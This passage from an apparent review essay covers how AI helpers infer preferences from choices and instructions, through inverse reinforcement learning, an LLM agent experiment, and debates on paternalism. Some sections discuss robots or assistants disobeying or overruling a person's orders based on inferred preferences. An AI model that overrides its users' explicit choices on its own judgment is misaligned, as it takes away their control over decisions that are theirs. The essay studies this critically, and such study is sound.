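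For example, a reward function might give someone 900 for checking into a hotel and take away 1,000 when they leave the next day. If they value a reward tomorrow at 0.9 of the same reward today, a night there is worth 900 − 0.9 × 1,000 = 0. They then behave exactly like someone who doesn't care about hotels, and a program that assumes a discount factor of 0.9 cannot tell the two apart. If the program happens to choose the hotel reward function but the person's real factor is 0.91, a night in the hotel comes out at 900 − 910 = −10, a much larger difference than the 0.41 between cake and fruit. A helper who relied on this reward function would go to great lengths to keep the person out of hotels, or would keep booking them in if the factor were 0.89. Multiplying both amounts by a thousand would make the mistake a thousand times worse, so any error in the discount factor, however small, could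 lead to serious harm.

Researchers call this kind of change to a reward function potential shaping. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that one person's behaviour cannot rule out such changes, even if the noisy-choice model is exactly right. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to a much wider class of situations and actions. The changes can do harm only when the discount factor is wrong, because with the correct factor they leave the ranking of plans unchanged.

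A program that excluded such extreme swings would avoid the hotel problem. Skalse and Abate agree that narrowing the range of possible reward functions might help, as long as the range still includes the true one. Their theorems show what errors can occur, but not how often they do.

Skalse and Abate also report that getting β wrong does no harm, because it only rescales the rewards. If Ruth's β is 0.5 instead of 1, cake is worth 0.82 more to her instead of 0.41, and it still comes first. This seems to conflict with *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, in which Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues found that overestimating β can be very harmful. But Skalse and Abate assume that the program has the exact probability of each action, while Ghosal's programs had only a few observations. Suppose someone picks an option that is 2 units worse for them than the alternative.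 With β = 1, a mistake of that size has a 12% chance, so the program still allows for the possibility that it was a mistake. With β = 5, the chance is about 1 in 22,000, so the program infers that the person almost certainly wanted the worse option. When β is uncertain, it is therefore better to underestimate it than to overestimate it.

### Learning the mistakes first

A program with the wrong model may show no sign of error. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a model can fit the behaviour perfectly and still give the wrong rewards. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) offers a simpler way to compute rewards, but these can also differ from what the person wants if the assumed model of choice is wrong.

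But a helper may not always need the exact reward function. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites work from 2021 showing that some predictions about what people would do in new circumstances hold for every reward function that fits their observed behaviour. Similarly, if every plausible explanation of a man's behaviour implies that he would be better off with a shorter commute, his helper can look for a shorter commute without deciding which explanation is right.

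Another approach is to study people's errors where the goal is already known. Ghosal and colleagues give people a task, tell them what counts as success, and estimate β from how well they do. The program then uses that estimate to infer unknown goals. In simulations, this improved its inferences even when the errors were systematic rather than random. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes skipping the model of the person. A program would see many examples of behaviour together with the rewards behind it, and learn to infer the rewards from the behaviour. *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) looks for tasks that would reveal the limits on a person's planning.

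This seems to be the most promising response to the theorem, because it replaces a guess about people's errors with a measurement. It still assumes that people make the same errors when pursuing their own goals as when pursuing assigned ones. That is plausible for misjudging gravity in a computer game, but much less so for temptation. Paying Ruth a pound for every red counter she picks out of a box would show how often she makes mistakes, but not how hard she finds it to resist a cake. To measure that, the program would need a record of lunches that included what she wanted at each one, and Ruth would probably have to supply that information.

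## When past choices guide a helper better than instructions

If Ruth gave the program written instructions for her lunch, she might leave out something important, as people often do when they put their wants into words. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) gives the example of a traveller who tells an AI agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington. The agent may buy a non-refundable ticket with an extremely long layover, which the traveller would have refused but didn't think to rule out. If she had turned down long layovers before, the agent could have learned this from her past bookings.

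### Thirteen gambles and an instruction

Ellis and Huang tested whether choices or instructions guide a helper better when the decisions involve risk. They recruited American adults online in early 2026 and analysed the answers of 267 people, leaving out those whose instructions were useless or included pasted text. Each person chose one gamble from each of 13 pairs, then wrote an instruction for an AI agent that would choose between similar gambles for them. They had to spend at least a minute on the instruction page and could look back at their choices as they wrote.

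Everyone then made their own choice in each of 13 new pairs, without knowing that the researchers would use these choices to grade the agents. Their bonus could depend on an agent's choice as well as on one of their own, so they had a reason to write clearly.

For each person, one agent received only the 13 earlier choices and another received only the instruction. Both agents were copies of Claude Opus 4.5, a language model from Anthropic.

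| What the agent knew about the person | Later choices it predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% |
| Two choices with an obvious answer | 68% |
| The person's own instruction | 71% |
| An instruction that an AI wrote from the person's 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |

The lead of choices over instructions is unlikely to be luck, but it is small, at less than half a question in 13. It looks better when measured from the 65% that an agent can get without knowing anything about the person, because the instruction added 6 percentage points to that and the choices added 9. A standard economic formula for attitudes to risk, fitted to the same 13 choices, got 75%, so a cleverer agent probably would not have learned much more from them.

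Two choices between closely matched gambles did as well as the instruction, and so did two choices from the sets designed to detect violations of expected utility. Choices with an obvious answer helped less, because nearly everyone makes them the same way. A helper with little time should therefore look for decisions that people with different tastes would make differently.

### Why the instructions fell short

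The instructions did worse because people had not written good ones, not because the agent was unable to follow instructions. Ellis and Huang tested this by giving Claude each person's 13 choices and asking it to write the instruction instead. An agent that saw only Claude's instruction did about as well as one that saw the choices.

The AI's instructions averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for people's. People used words like "highest" and "chance" more often, while the AI more often used "expected" and "value". An instruction like "pick the one with the highest chance of winning" leaves out how much money the person would give up for a slightly better chance, which the agent needs to know when the gambles are close.

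People might have written better instructions if they'd had an hour, or someone asking them questions, so these results don't show that people can't describe what they want. An AI doesn't always write better instructions than people do, either. When the researchers repeated the analysis with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the instructions it wrote were no more useful than people's own, though it scored 74% when it used the ones Claude had written.

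### Who gained, and who could tell

The agent that saw the choices did better for 46% of people, the agent that saw the instruction did better for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. The gap was smaller for people who were more patient or more comfortable with AI, perhaps because they took more care over the instruction.

The advantage of seeing a person's choices rather than their instruction was larger for people who made Allais-type choices. The 13 pairs gave each person four chances to reverse a preference in a way that violates expected utility theory. The two agents were about equally accurate for people who never made such a reversal. With each additional reversal, accuracy was 4.1 points lower for the agent that saw the instruction and 2.6 points lower for the one that saw the choices. For someone with all four reversals, these estimates imply accuracy of about 61% from the instruction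 and 68% from the choices.

Ellis and Huang suggest that people who depart from expected utility have more to explain to a helper than people who follow it, who only have to describe how much they value different amounts of money. For example, someone who gives extra weight to small chances has to describe that as well, and may never have noticed doing it.

Before making their later choices, people also decided which of the two agents they would rather use. Leaving out ties, 56% picked the one that proved more accurate, which is not reliably better than chance. Most people (82%) picked an agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, so the problem was their expectations. Those who chose to give an instruction thought it would do better, but on average it did worse. Those who chose to share their past choices were right on average about which was better, but they greatly overestimated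 the difference.

It is hard to judge which agent is better, because nobody had seen either one at work and, with 13 questions, a single lucky guess could decide the result. A company that offers both methods could make the judgment easier by hiding a few of the customer's past choices, letting each agent predict them, and showing the customer the results.

### Matching a choice and helping the person

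The experiment measured how well an agent predicted people's later choices, not how much it helped them. Suppose a man writes "always take the higher average payout" but then repeatedly takes the certain money. An agent that follows his instruction will score badly, whatever the reason for the mismatch. It may still serve him better than an agent that copies his choices if the instruction was his considered aim and he lost his nerve when he saw the gambles. But if he was reciting a rule from a statistics course and really does hate risk, the agent that copies his choices is the better helper.

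This matters most for the people with the most reversals, because copying choices had its largest advantage with them. Whether copying helps them depends on whether their Allais-type choices are mistakes, which earlier experiments did not settle. Some of them may have been careless. Someone who tossed a coin for every question would reverse two of the four preferences on average, and no agent could predict their answers. Carelessness could therefore explain why these people were harder to predict, but not why their choices were the better guide.

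For many everyday decisions, people mostly want a helper to predict what they would choose. Someone who sends an assistant out for coffee wants the coffee they would have bought themselves. It is difficult to know which decisions are like this.

### Groceries, pensions and a bad knee

*How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) lists five warning signs that people's choices may differ from their normative preferences: passive choice, complexity, little personal experience, third-party marketing, and trade-offs over time. These signs give quite different results when applied to three decisions.

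| Warning sign | Weekly grocery order | Pension with a default | Single medical decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive choice | Only if the shop refills the basket | Yes | If the patient just goes along with the doctor |
| Complexity | Low | High | High |
| Little experience | No | Yes, since most people retire once | Yes |
| Marketing | Some | Some, especially for funds | Depends on who is selling the treatment |
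| Trade-offs over time | For crisps and wine | Over decades | Usually |

A man who has tried most of the oats in the shop and bought the same ones every week for three years is very likely to want them next week, because he finds out every morning whether he likes them. Beshears and colleagues describe how this kind of feedback can also change what people do with credit cards. New customers pay four times as much in fees as experienced ones, and each time a customer pays a fee, such as one for late payment, their chance of paying it again the next month falls by a third. A helper who learned only from a customer's first months might mistake late payment for a preference. It is better to give more weight to what people do once they have had time to learn.

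The grocery order can also mislead a helper. If the shop's website fills the basket with last week's items, a jar of olives may keep arriving because nobody has bothered to remove it. A helper could leave the olives out once, tell the man, and see whether he puts them back. He may also buy crisps every week and wish he didn't. Even then, an order placed on Monday for Thursday delivery is probably a better guide than what he eats from the cupboard at midnight.

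Whether workers join a pension plan can depend heavily on the default. Beshears and colleagues report on four companies that changed what happened to new employees who did nothing. When employees had to sign up, between 25% and 43% were in the plan after six months. When the company enrolled them automatically and let them leave, between 86% and 96% were. A helper who inferred workers' wishes from these choices would conclude that most don't want a pension under the first rule and that nearly all do under the second.

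The complexity of a pension plan also affects whether workers join. In one study, participation was 1.5 to 2 percentage points lower for every ten extra funds on the menu, though a longer list of funds gives workers little reason to go without a pension. At two firms that let workers join by accepting a single ready-made plan, participation rose by 10 to 22 percentage points, even though all the old options were still available.

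What workers say can be a better guide here than what they do. At one company, two-thirds of those surveyed said they were saving too little. A third of them planned to save more within the next two months, and almost none did. An agent graded like those of Ellis and Huang would have scored best by ignoring these plans and predicting no change, which would have been accurate but not much help to the workers.

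A helper can get better evidence by making people choose. One firm told new employees to say yes or no to the pension within 30 days, and about 95% did. Enrolment was between the levels under opt-in and automatic enrolment, slightly closer to the level under automatic enrolment. Beshears and colleagues also suggest looking at what long-serving workers do, what people with financial training do, and what workers say they want. They argue that governments should give advice only where such measures tend to agree, and they thought many of the measures did agree about saving.

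Past choices help least with the medical decision, because hardly any of them are relevant. Suppose a woman has to decide whether to have an operation on her knee. She has never had one, so a helper can only look at choices that resemble it slightly, such as her avoiding the dentist. The helper would learn much more if she said that she wants to manage the stairs to her flat and doesn't mind a slow recovery.

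Even her final choice is weaker evidence than the man's choice of oats, since she has to compare unfamiliar risks and imagine results that may last for decades. A doctor can partly make up for this by explaining the risks and putting her in touch with people who had the operation and people who refused it. They have lived with the consequences, though they may have got used to them.

### Orders that contain slips

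Instructions are choices too, so a helper can use old instructions to interpret a new one. In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled a person who gives a robot an order at every step and a robot that decides whether to obey. The person knows what they want but sometimes orders the wrong thing. Their orders follow the same noisy-choice model that earlier programs used to infer goals. The robot uses all the orders so far to estimate how much the person cares about each feature of the options. It then does whatever is best according to that estimate, even if the latest order was for something else.

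"Should Robots Be Obedient?" proves that a robot with a correct model of the person, making the best use of that person's orders, does at least as well on average as a robot that always obeys. It does strictly better unless the person never makes a mistake, in which case it also always obeys.

Suppose a woman orders coffee every week and likes the dark roast better than the mild by 1 unit. With β = 1, she orders the dark roast 73% of the time and clicks on the mild by mistake the other 27%, so an assistant that always obeys brings the wrong coffee about one week in four. An assistant that has seen fifty orders can work out that she prefers the dark roast and bring it every week. The more often people make mistakes, the more such an assistant can eventually improve on their orders, but the longer it takes to learn, because each order is weaker evidence.

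Now suppose she never clicks by mistake. She orders the mild roast when her father visits, because the dark one upsets his stomach. The assistant's model doesn't account for visitors, so the assistant treats these orders as mistakes and brings the dark roast anyway. It is now wrong in 27% of weeks, when always obeying her would have been right every week.

Milli and colleagues found the same problem in simulations. A robot whose model left out things the person cared about disobeyed too often, and could do worse than one that always followed orders. Including irrelevant features was much safer. If the robot's model included the colour of the tin and the woman didn't care about it, the robot would obey more than it needed to, but it would still do better than one that always followed orders and would eventually learn that the colour didn't matter.

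They also propose a way for the robot to notice that its model is missing something. Suppose the assistant's model contains only price, and the woman orders the middle-priced of three coffees. No weight on price makes that coffee the best choice, because she would have ordered the cheapest if she wanted to save money and the most expensive if she liked paying more. One such order might be a slip, but several would suggest that she cares about something else.

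The robot obeys the first ten orders and checks, for each, whether the preferences it would infer from that order alone would lead it to do the same thing. If they often wouldn't, it keeps obeying. In the simulations, this reduced the harm from missing features and made the robot no less helpful in the long run when none were missing.

The proof assumes that people's errors are random, so it doesn't help with Ruth, because we can't tell from her orders whether she likes cake or is only tempted by it. Milli and colleagues accept that real people's errors aren't so random, and they recommend that robots lean towards obedience until the models improve. The coffee assistant could simply ask whether she meant to order the mild.

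### Right decision, wrong reason

Even an adviser who always agrees with someone's decisions may not be the one they want to consult. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, asked 121 people in the United States and Britain to complete a questionnaire about their values. The participants then read eight everyday dilemmas, each with advice from three chatbots. In one, the user has to choose between a close friend's birthday party and preparing for a presentation at work. Someone whose answers put caring for others above achievement would see advice like this:

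| What the chatbot matched | Its advice |
|---|---|
| Decision and reason | Go, because being there shows Maya that you care |
| Decision only | Go, because it will strengthen your reputation |
| Reason only | Stay at home, because looking after the friendship includes not overextending yourself |

People most often wanted to ask the chatbot that shared their reasons but recommended the opposite decision (40% of choices). The chatbot that matched both their reasons and their decision got 31%, and the one that matched only their decision got 29%.

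When people considered the same chatbots for new tasks, such as replying to an apology or screening job applicants, they no longer had a clear favourite. They were also less willing to use any of the chatbots for larger roles. They turned down all three in 12% of cases when the chatbot would only advise, 27% when it would draft a message for them to check, and 38% when it would act for them. The advising and acting figures come from the same six situations, but the drafting figure comes from different tasks.

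Park and colleagues inferred each participant's decision in the dilemmas from the questionnaire, without asking what they would do. Someone who cares a lot about friends might still stay at home before a big presentation, and would then have picked the supposedly opposing chatbot because it agreed with them. People may like advisers who share their values and challenge their decisions, but the study doesn't establish this.

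A person's reasons matter to anyone learning from her choices, because they affect what she will want next time. If a woman goes to her friend Maya's party out of affection, but her assistant thinks she went to help her reputation, it will predict badly how she wants to spend later evenings. It may send her to a reception full of senior managers on the night Maya is moving house, when she would rather help Maya.

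### What an instruction adds

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. Under the October 2026 version, which OpenAI introduced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models should serve what people value, and instructions are ordinarily the clearest signal of what that is.

This is consistent with the result on gambles, because most requests are unlike those gambles. Someone who asks for a table for four on Friday supplies facts that no record of past dinners contains. In the experiment, people had no such facts to pass on. The agent only needed to know their general attitude to risk, and past choices are good evidence of that. Besides providing evidence, an instruction also asks the helper to do something.

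Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new part of the Model Spec on how a model should use earlier conversations and memories to understand what people prefer. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that the model should not generalise too far from this history or let it override the details of a request.

Mowshowitz quotes a passage that warns against a model that follows instructions only literally, and against one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can point out that they might regret it, but it should not treat its guess about their eventual decision as one they have already made. OpenAI says its current models do not yet fully meet these aims, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026).

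Ellis and Huang looked at what models do when past choices and instructions conflict. In about a quarter of cases, a Claude agent that saw only the choices and one that saw only the instruction picked different gambles. In those cases, a Claude agent that saw both followed the instruction 67% of the time. GPT-5.4 followed it in 49% of its own conflicts. Given the overall scores of 74% for choices and 71% for instructions, the choices must have been right in about 56% of Claude's conflicts and the instruction in about 44%. Always following either one would therefore have led to wrong predictions in a large share of these conflicts.

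A helper often doesn't have to pick between instructions and past choices. The traveller's agent could search for the cheapest flight, as she asked. If it saw from her past bookings that she has never accepted a layover of more than four hours, it could also show her how much she would save by accepting one now. Or it could turn her choices into a written description, as Claude did in the experiment, and then ask her to correct it. Someone who makes Allais-type choices might read that they usually give up a few dollars of average payoff to avoid any chance of getting nothing. They could reply that this is exactly what they want, or that they had no idea they were doing it and would like the agent not to follow that pattern.

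## Whether a helper may go against a person's choices

The helper's job is easy when a client reads a description of their own habits and rejects one of them. It is harder when the client understands everything and gives a clear answer that the helper is sure is bad for them.

Suppose a retired printer is losing his sight to cataracts and can no longer read, which was his main pleasure. An operation lasting less than an hour would almost certainly restore his sight. He has talked to friends who had it, he can explain the risks, and he agrees that he would be happier afterwards. He still refuses, and admits that this is mostly stubbornness.

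Suppose a patient refuses surgery that would save his sight. His refusal is poor evidence that going blind is good for him if he doesn't think so himself. The surgeon still may not operate, because the choice is the patient's to make. A choice can deserve respect for that reason, as well as because it is evidence of what is good for the person.

One might explain the surgeon's restraint by the harm that force would do, since it would terrify the man and put other people off seeing doctors. But suppose he is already under anaesthetic for a hernia, and an eye surgeon is free. Nobody else would hear of it, and he would probably wake up delighted. Most people would still think the surgeon had wronged him, which is hard to explain if his refusal mattered only as a guide to his welfare. (One could reply that surgeons who never do this cause less harm in the long run than surgeons who judge case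 by case. That may be true, but it doesn't seem to be what this man could complain about.)

A person's preferences can be evidence of what is good for them even when they have no right to decide. A toddler who screams whenever a particular babysitter arrives gives her parents excellent evidence about what is good for her, but they still decide who looks after her.

### Knowing best and having the last word

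In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill gave two reasons for respecting people's choices. The first is that the choices are theirs to make. Mill wrote that over their own body and mind "the individual is sovereign", and that only preventing harm to others justifies using power over people against their will. The second is that ordinary people have far better means of knowing their own feelings and circumstances than anyone else has. When society overrules them, it has to rely on general presumptions, which may not fit the case.

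The argument from knowledge is strong for feelings but weaker for facts. The man in the Thai restaurant knew better than anyone how badly he slept, but he didn't know why. The argument also weakens as helpers learn more about the person. An assistant that has read someone's messages for ten years might predict better than they can what would please them. If knowledge were the only reason to defer to people, such an assistant could gradually gain the authority to overrule them. Anyone who finds this alarming is probably relying on Mill's claim about sovereignty.

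Bernheim also starts from a presumption in favour of people's own judgment, on the grounds that it is their life and only they know how they feel. The presumption is strongest for what Bernheim calls direct judgments, which concern the outcomes people care about for their own sake. Indirect judgments concern the things that lead to those outcomes. The woman who took the yellow box expecting bananas made a bad indirect judgment about the box, but nothing was wrong with her direct judgment that she likes apples better than pears. According to Bernheim, behavioural economics has discredited only indirect judgments. A helper may therefore correct her belief about the box, but not her taste in fruit.

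Bernheim gives choices priority over reports of happiness too. People who have had a colostomy, an operation that diverts the bowel to an opening in the abdomen, report being about as happy as everyone else, but many would pay large sums to reverse it. A helper who looked only at their reported happiness would see no reason to help them reverse it.

This is a good case for taking choices seriously as evidence, but one of Bernheim's grounds doesn't support that conclusion. The fact that my life is my own is a reason to let me decide, but it doesn't make me more likely to be right. Even though the surgeon should leave the printer alone, an economist measuring the printer's welfare should not count his blindness as a benefit to him just because he chose it.

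### Warning, steering and stopping

In *On Liberty*, Mill also considers a man who starts to cross an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, Mill argues, a bystander may seize him, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. If the bridge is merely risky, and the man is an adult in his right mind, the bystander should warn him and then let him cross.

The nudge is a newer, third option between warning a person and seizing them. *Libertarian Paternalism* (2016) quotes the standard definition, from a book by Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein. A nudge changes people's behaviour in a predictable way without forbidding any option or significantly changing their economic incentives, and it must be easy and cheap to avoid. Painting an arrow towards a safer bridge would be a nudge.

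A helper needs more evidence to nudge than to advise, and usually still more to overrule. Suppose an employer has 100 workers without a pension. Joining would make some of them better off by 10 and the others, who ought to pay off their debts first, worse off by 10. If the employer only gives advice, a third of those who would gain join, and nobody else does. If the employer enrols everyone automatically, those who would gain stay in. Half of the others opt out, which leaves them worse off by 1 because of the paperwork, and the rest never get round to it. If the employer makes the pension compulsory, everyone joins.

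| | Total benefit if 60 would gain and 40 would lose | Total benefit if 30 would gain and 70 would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | 200 | 100 |
| Automatic enrolment | 380 | −85 |
| Compulsion | 200 | −400 |

The advice does some good even if the employer has misjudged the workers. Automatic enrolment does best when most workers would gain from a pension. Otherwise it does harm, because inertia keeps people enrolled whether or not the pension suits them. Compulsion could do better than automatic enrolment only if many of the workers who would gain opted out by mistake.

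The economist Colin Camerer and colleagues defended measures like automatic enrolment as "asymmetric paternalism". Korobkin (2009) explains in *Libertarian Welfarism* that the idea is to greatly help people who would otherwise choose badly, while placing a comparatively small burden on everyone else. That is a sensible aim, but the burden is small only if the people who should opt out notice that they can. Tests for mistakes also flag sound choices as mistakes, so an employer may overestimate how many workers need the help.

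In these sums, the workers' choices count only as evidence of what would benefit them. But a woman who gains 10 from a compulsory pension can still object that it was her money.

### Better off, as judged by themselves

Sunstein and Thaler (2003), in *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not an Oxymoron*, argue that some paternalism is unavoidable. For example, a canteen manager has to put something at the front of the counter, so she may as well choose an order that is good for her customers, while leaving every dish available.

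She could arrange the dishes by how quickly they go cold and ignore the effect on customers, but it is hard to see why she should if she knows that one order is better for customers and costs nothing extra.

Thaler and Sunstein want nudges to make people better off "as judged by themselves". In *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics*, Sunstein compares a good nudge to a GPS device, which suggests a route to the driver's chosen destination but lets her ignore it. Sunstein (2024) says that in many cases people likewise know what they want and need help getting there. In many others, people agree that they have a self-control problem. The difficult cases include those in which people would be content with whatever they had been steered towards.

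Joe, who is content with either cake or fruit, whichever is at the front, may be an example. If he has no ranking apart from the layout, as critics of the inner rational agent think possible, then he has no preference for a helper to follow, like a driver who gives a GPS no destination. Sunstein suggests that planners could then study welfare directly, or find out what informed people pick when they must choose actively. Either might be a reasonable way to arrange a counter, but a direct study of welfare needs a standard that may not be Joe's, and a survey of informed customers shows what other people like.

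The standard can also permit too much. The printer agrees that he would be better off with the operation, so by his own judgment the hospital would help him by booking an appointment that he could cancel with one phone call. Booking one before he has made up his mind seems fine, but booking one every month after he has said no would be harassment, even though he could easily cancel each one.

### Judging the menu instead of the meal

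Robert Sugden, who doubts that Joe has a hidden preference at all, would judge institutions by what people are able to get, rather than by whether they end up with what is best for them. Under his opportunity criterion, which dates from 2004, a menu that contains everything on another menu and something more gives a person at least as much opportunity. In a market, nothing should stop two people from trading at a price they both accept.

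The criterion does not require coherent preferences, since a canteen that sells both cake and fruit can serve Joe whichever he wants that day. Sugden proved that competitive markets do well by this standard even when customers' preferences are unstable. He also addresses his advice to the people themselves rather than to a benevolent planner who wants to improve their lives. He suggests rules that they could each agree to live under because each gets more of what they may turn out to want.

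People sometimes want fewer options. In the phone experiment, most people who could limit their own use did so. In a 2017 article on nudges towards healthy eating, Sugden argued that people who say they ought to eat better are not necessarily asking anyone to steer them. This is a fair point about people who only say they should change, but the phone users chose to limit themselves. A shop that sells them a lock gives them one more option today and one fewer tomorrow, and counting the options doesn't settle whether they are better off.

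If a canteen has space for only two dishes, the manager can't use inclusion to compare a menu of cake and soup with one of fruit and soup, because neither includes everything in the other. And a client who asks which of two dishes to have learns little from hearing that both are available. Sugden meant the criterion for markets and public institutions, where it is a useful check on planners, but a personal adviser needs something else.

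### What people do with a stranger's options

Whoever helps people "as judged by themselves" first has to form a view of how they judge. Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels (2021), in *What Motivates Paternalism?*, tested how people do this when they have power over a stranger. In Cologne in 2018, they asked 303 people to decide which payments someone else could choose from. One of the menus was:

| Option | Today | In six months | Total |
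|---|---|---|---|
| Most patient | €0 | €15 | €15 |
| Middle | €2 | €12 | €14 |
| Least patient | €4 | €2 | €6 |

Participants could remove any options as long as they left at least one. They could also send the stranger a message or mark an option with a warning, so nobody had to remove an option just to express an opinion. Their own pay did not depend on what they removed. The stranger ranked all three options without knowing which were available, so removing one could not spare the stranger any temptation.

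Participants removed the least patient option 33% of the time, the middle one 12% and the most patient one 5%. About 45% of participants imposed a minimum level of patience at least once and no other kind of restriction, while 38% never removed anything. When participants removed an option, in 65% of cases they said the shorter menu was better for the stranger, and in 26% they said it was worse.

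Economists often justify such restrictions as a remedy for present bias. Ambuehl and colleagues tested this explanation by delaying every payment on some menus by a week, so that nothing was available immediately. Participants then chose more patiently for themselves and expected strangers to do the same. But they restricted the strangers' options at least as much, which suggests they disapproved of impatience in general.

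They did give some weight to what the strangers thought. On average, they let someone who was impatient and happy about it take €0.31 more today than someone who was impatient and often regretted it.

When participants knew nothing about the stranger, they relied on their own ideals. The researchers had measured each participant's patience several days earlier. Among those who ever removed an option, the most patient let strangers take about €1 less today than the least patient did, out of a possible difference of €5. Impatient participants should have been stricter if they were trying to protect strangers from weaknesses like their own. When all participants had to choose a single option for the stranger, the gap was about €1.66, and those who never restricted anyone showed the same tendency.

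Participants also expected strangers to choose much as they would themselves. Patient people therefore thought that a strict limit would affect hardly anyone. Among participants who imposed restrictions, 30% of the most patient quarter underestimated how many people their limits would affect, compared with 9% of the least patient quarter. Telling participants how people actually choose did not reduce this bias.

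Participants' views on real policies showed the same pattern. Those who binge-drank less often were more in favour of raising alcohol taxes in Switzerland, where they did not live, and non-smokers were more in favour of raising tobacco taxes there.

These were mostly students deciding about small sums, and few people want to give up €9 to have €4 today, so the restrictions may have done little harm. Ambuehl and colleagues take no position on that. But the result gives helpers reason for caution when they have to guess what a client wants. An engineer who decides which of a user's late-night clicks count as lapses may be applying the engineer's own view of how to spend an evening. Asking the user would help, since the participants in Cologne responded to what strangers said about themselves.

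### Norms for the role

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that an AI system should follow norms suited to its role instead of aiming to satisfy people's preferences. They point out that preferences change, depend on context and sometimes leave options unranked.

If a man orders a sixth whisky, the barman may refuse to serve him, his doctor may bring up his drinking at the next appointment, and his sister may take his car keys. A stranger at the next table should probably say nothing. The man's preference is the same in each case, so it can't explain why these people should act differently.

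Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that a general-purpose assistant should aim for the ideal of a good assistant, which does not assume that someone who wants something in one setting also wants it in another. When options are hard to compare, it helps the person understand them without pretending to know which is best. It may put the person's values ahead of their latest request, and it can refuse to help them harm others. Developers already do something similar, because the people who rate a chatbot's replies during training usually judge whether a reply is helpful or harmless rather than whether they would enjoy it.

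But someone has to choose the norms, and the people who fill a role can choose badly. For much of the twentieth century, many doctors thought their role required them to hide a cancer diagnosis from the patient. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people affected by a system to negotiate its norms. If those people can't agree, developers could use the norms those people would hypothetically agree to, or each group could run its own system if this did little harm to others.

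Negotiation would probably have exposed the doctors' mistake, since patients would have had a say. Hypothetical agreement is less reassuring because somebody has to work out what thousands of people would agree to, which is surely harder than working out what one of them would want if well informed. Researchers also seem not to have settled who should take part. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, examined 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most did not define values. They complain that the field hardly addresses whose values to use. Meanwhile, companies write the norms for their own products. When they publish them, as OpenAI does with its Model Spec, users can at least see which norms they object to.

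### Recording why something matters

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that helpers use "thick models of value", which represent why something matters to a person and how it fits with other things they care about, as well as how they rank their options. A ranking that puts career above family looks the same whether it comes from ambition or pressure from others. Economists can leave suspect choices out of the ranking, but the ranking doesn't show which ones are suspect. With a thick model, an assistant might find out that a user who asks for help with healthy living wants to enjoy moving about and has no interest in her cholesterol score.

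Their main example is a study by Oliver Klingefjord and colleagues, who asked Americans how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl considering an abortion. A language model interviewed each participant about what they would pay attention to in deciding. Some began with answers like "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible", but on reflection mentioned considerations such as whether she could talk to trusted mentors with more experience of life. Participants then judged whether someone who moved from one value to another would become wiser, and the researchers combined these judgments to find the values people thought wisest. In a representative sample, 89% said the process and its result were fair, even if their own value had not won.

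That is an impressive level of agreement on such a subject, but whoever designs the model has to decide what counts as a value. Klingefjord and colleagues count only criteria that people do not use merely as a means to something else, and they try to filter out ideological slogans. A devout participant might reply that obeying the Bible was the value, and that the interview had replaced it with something more acceptable to the interviewers. Edelman and colleagues compare their approach to a grammar, which limits the form of what people say but not the content. In this case, though, believers and others disagree partly about whether a commandment can be a value in its own right. Edelman and colleagues also acknowledge that the approach is still mostly theoretical, and ask whether values collected this way can guide an assistant as users would want.

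A richer model might show that the printer refuses his operation because he has always made a point of running his own life. The surgeon would then know to stop sending the printer's daughter to persuade him. But the printer already had the right to refuse when everyone thought he was just being stubborn.
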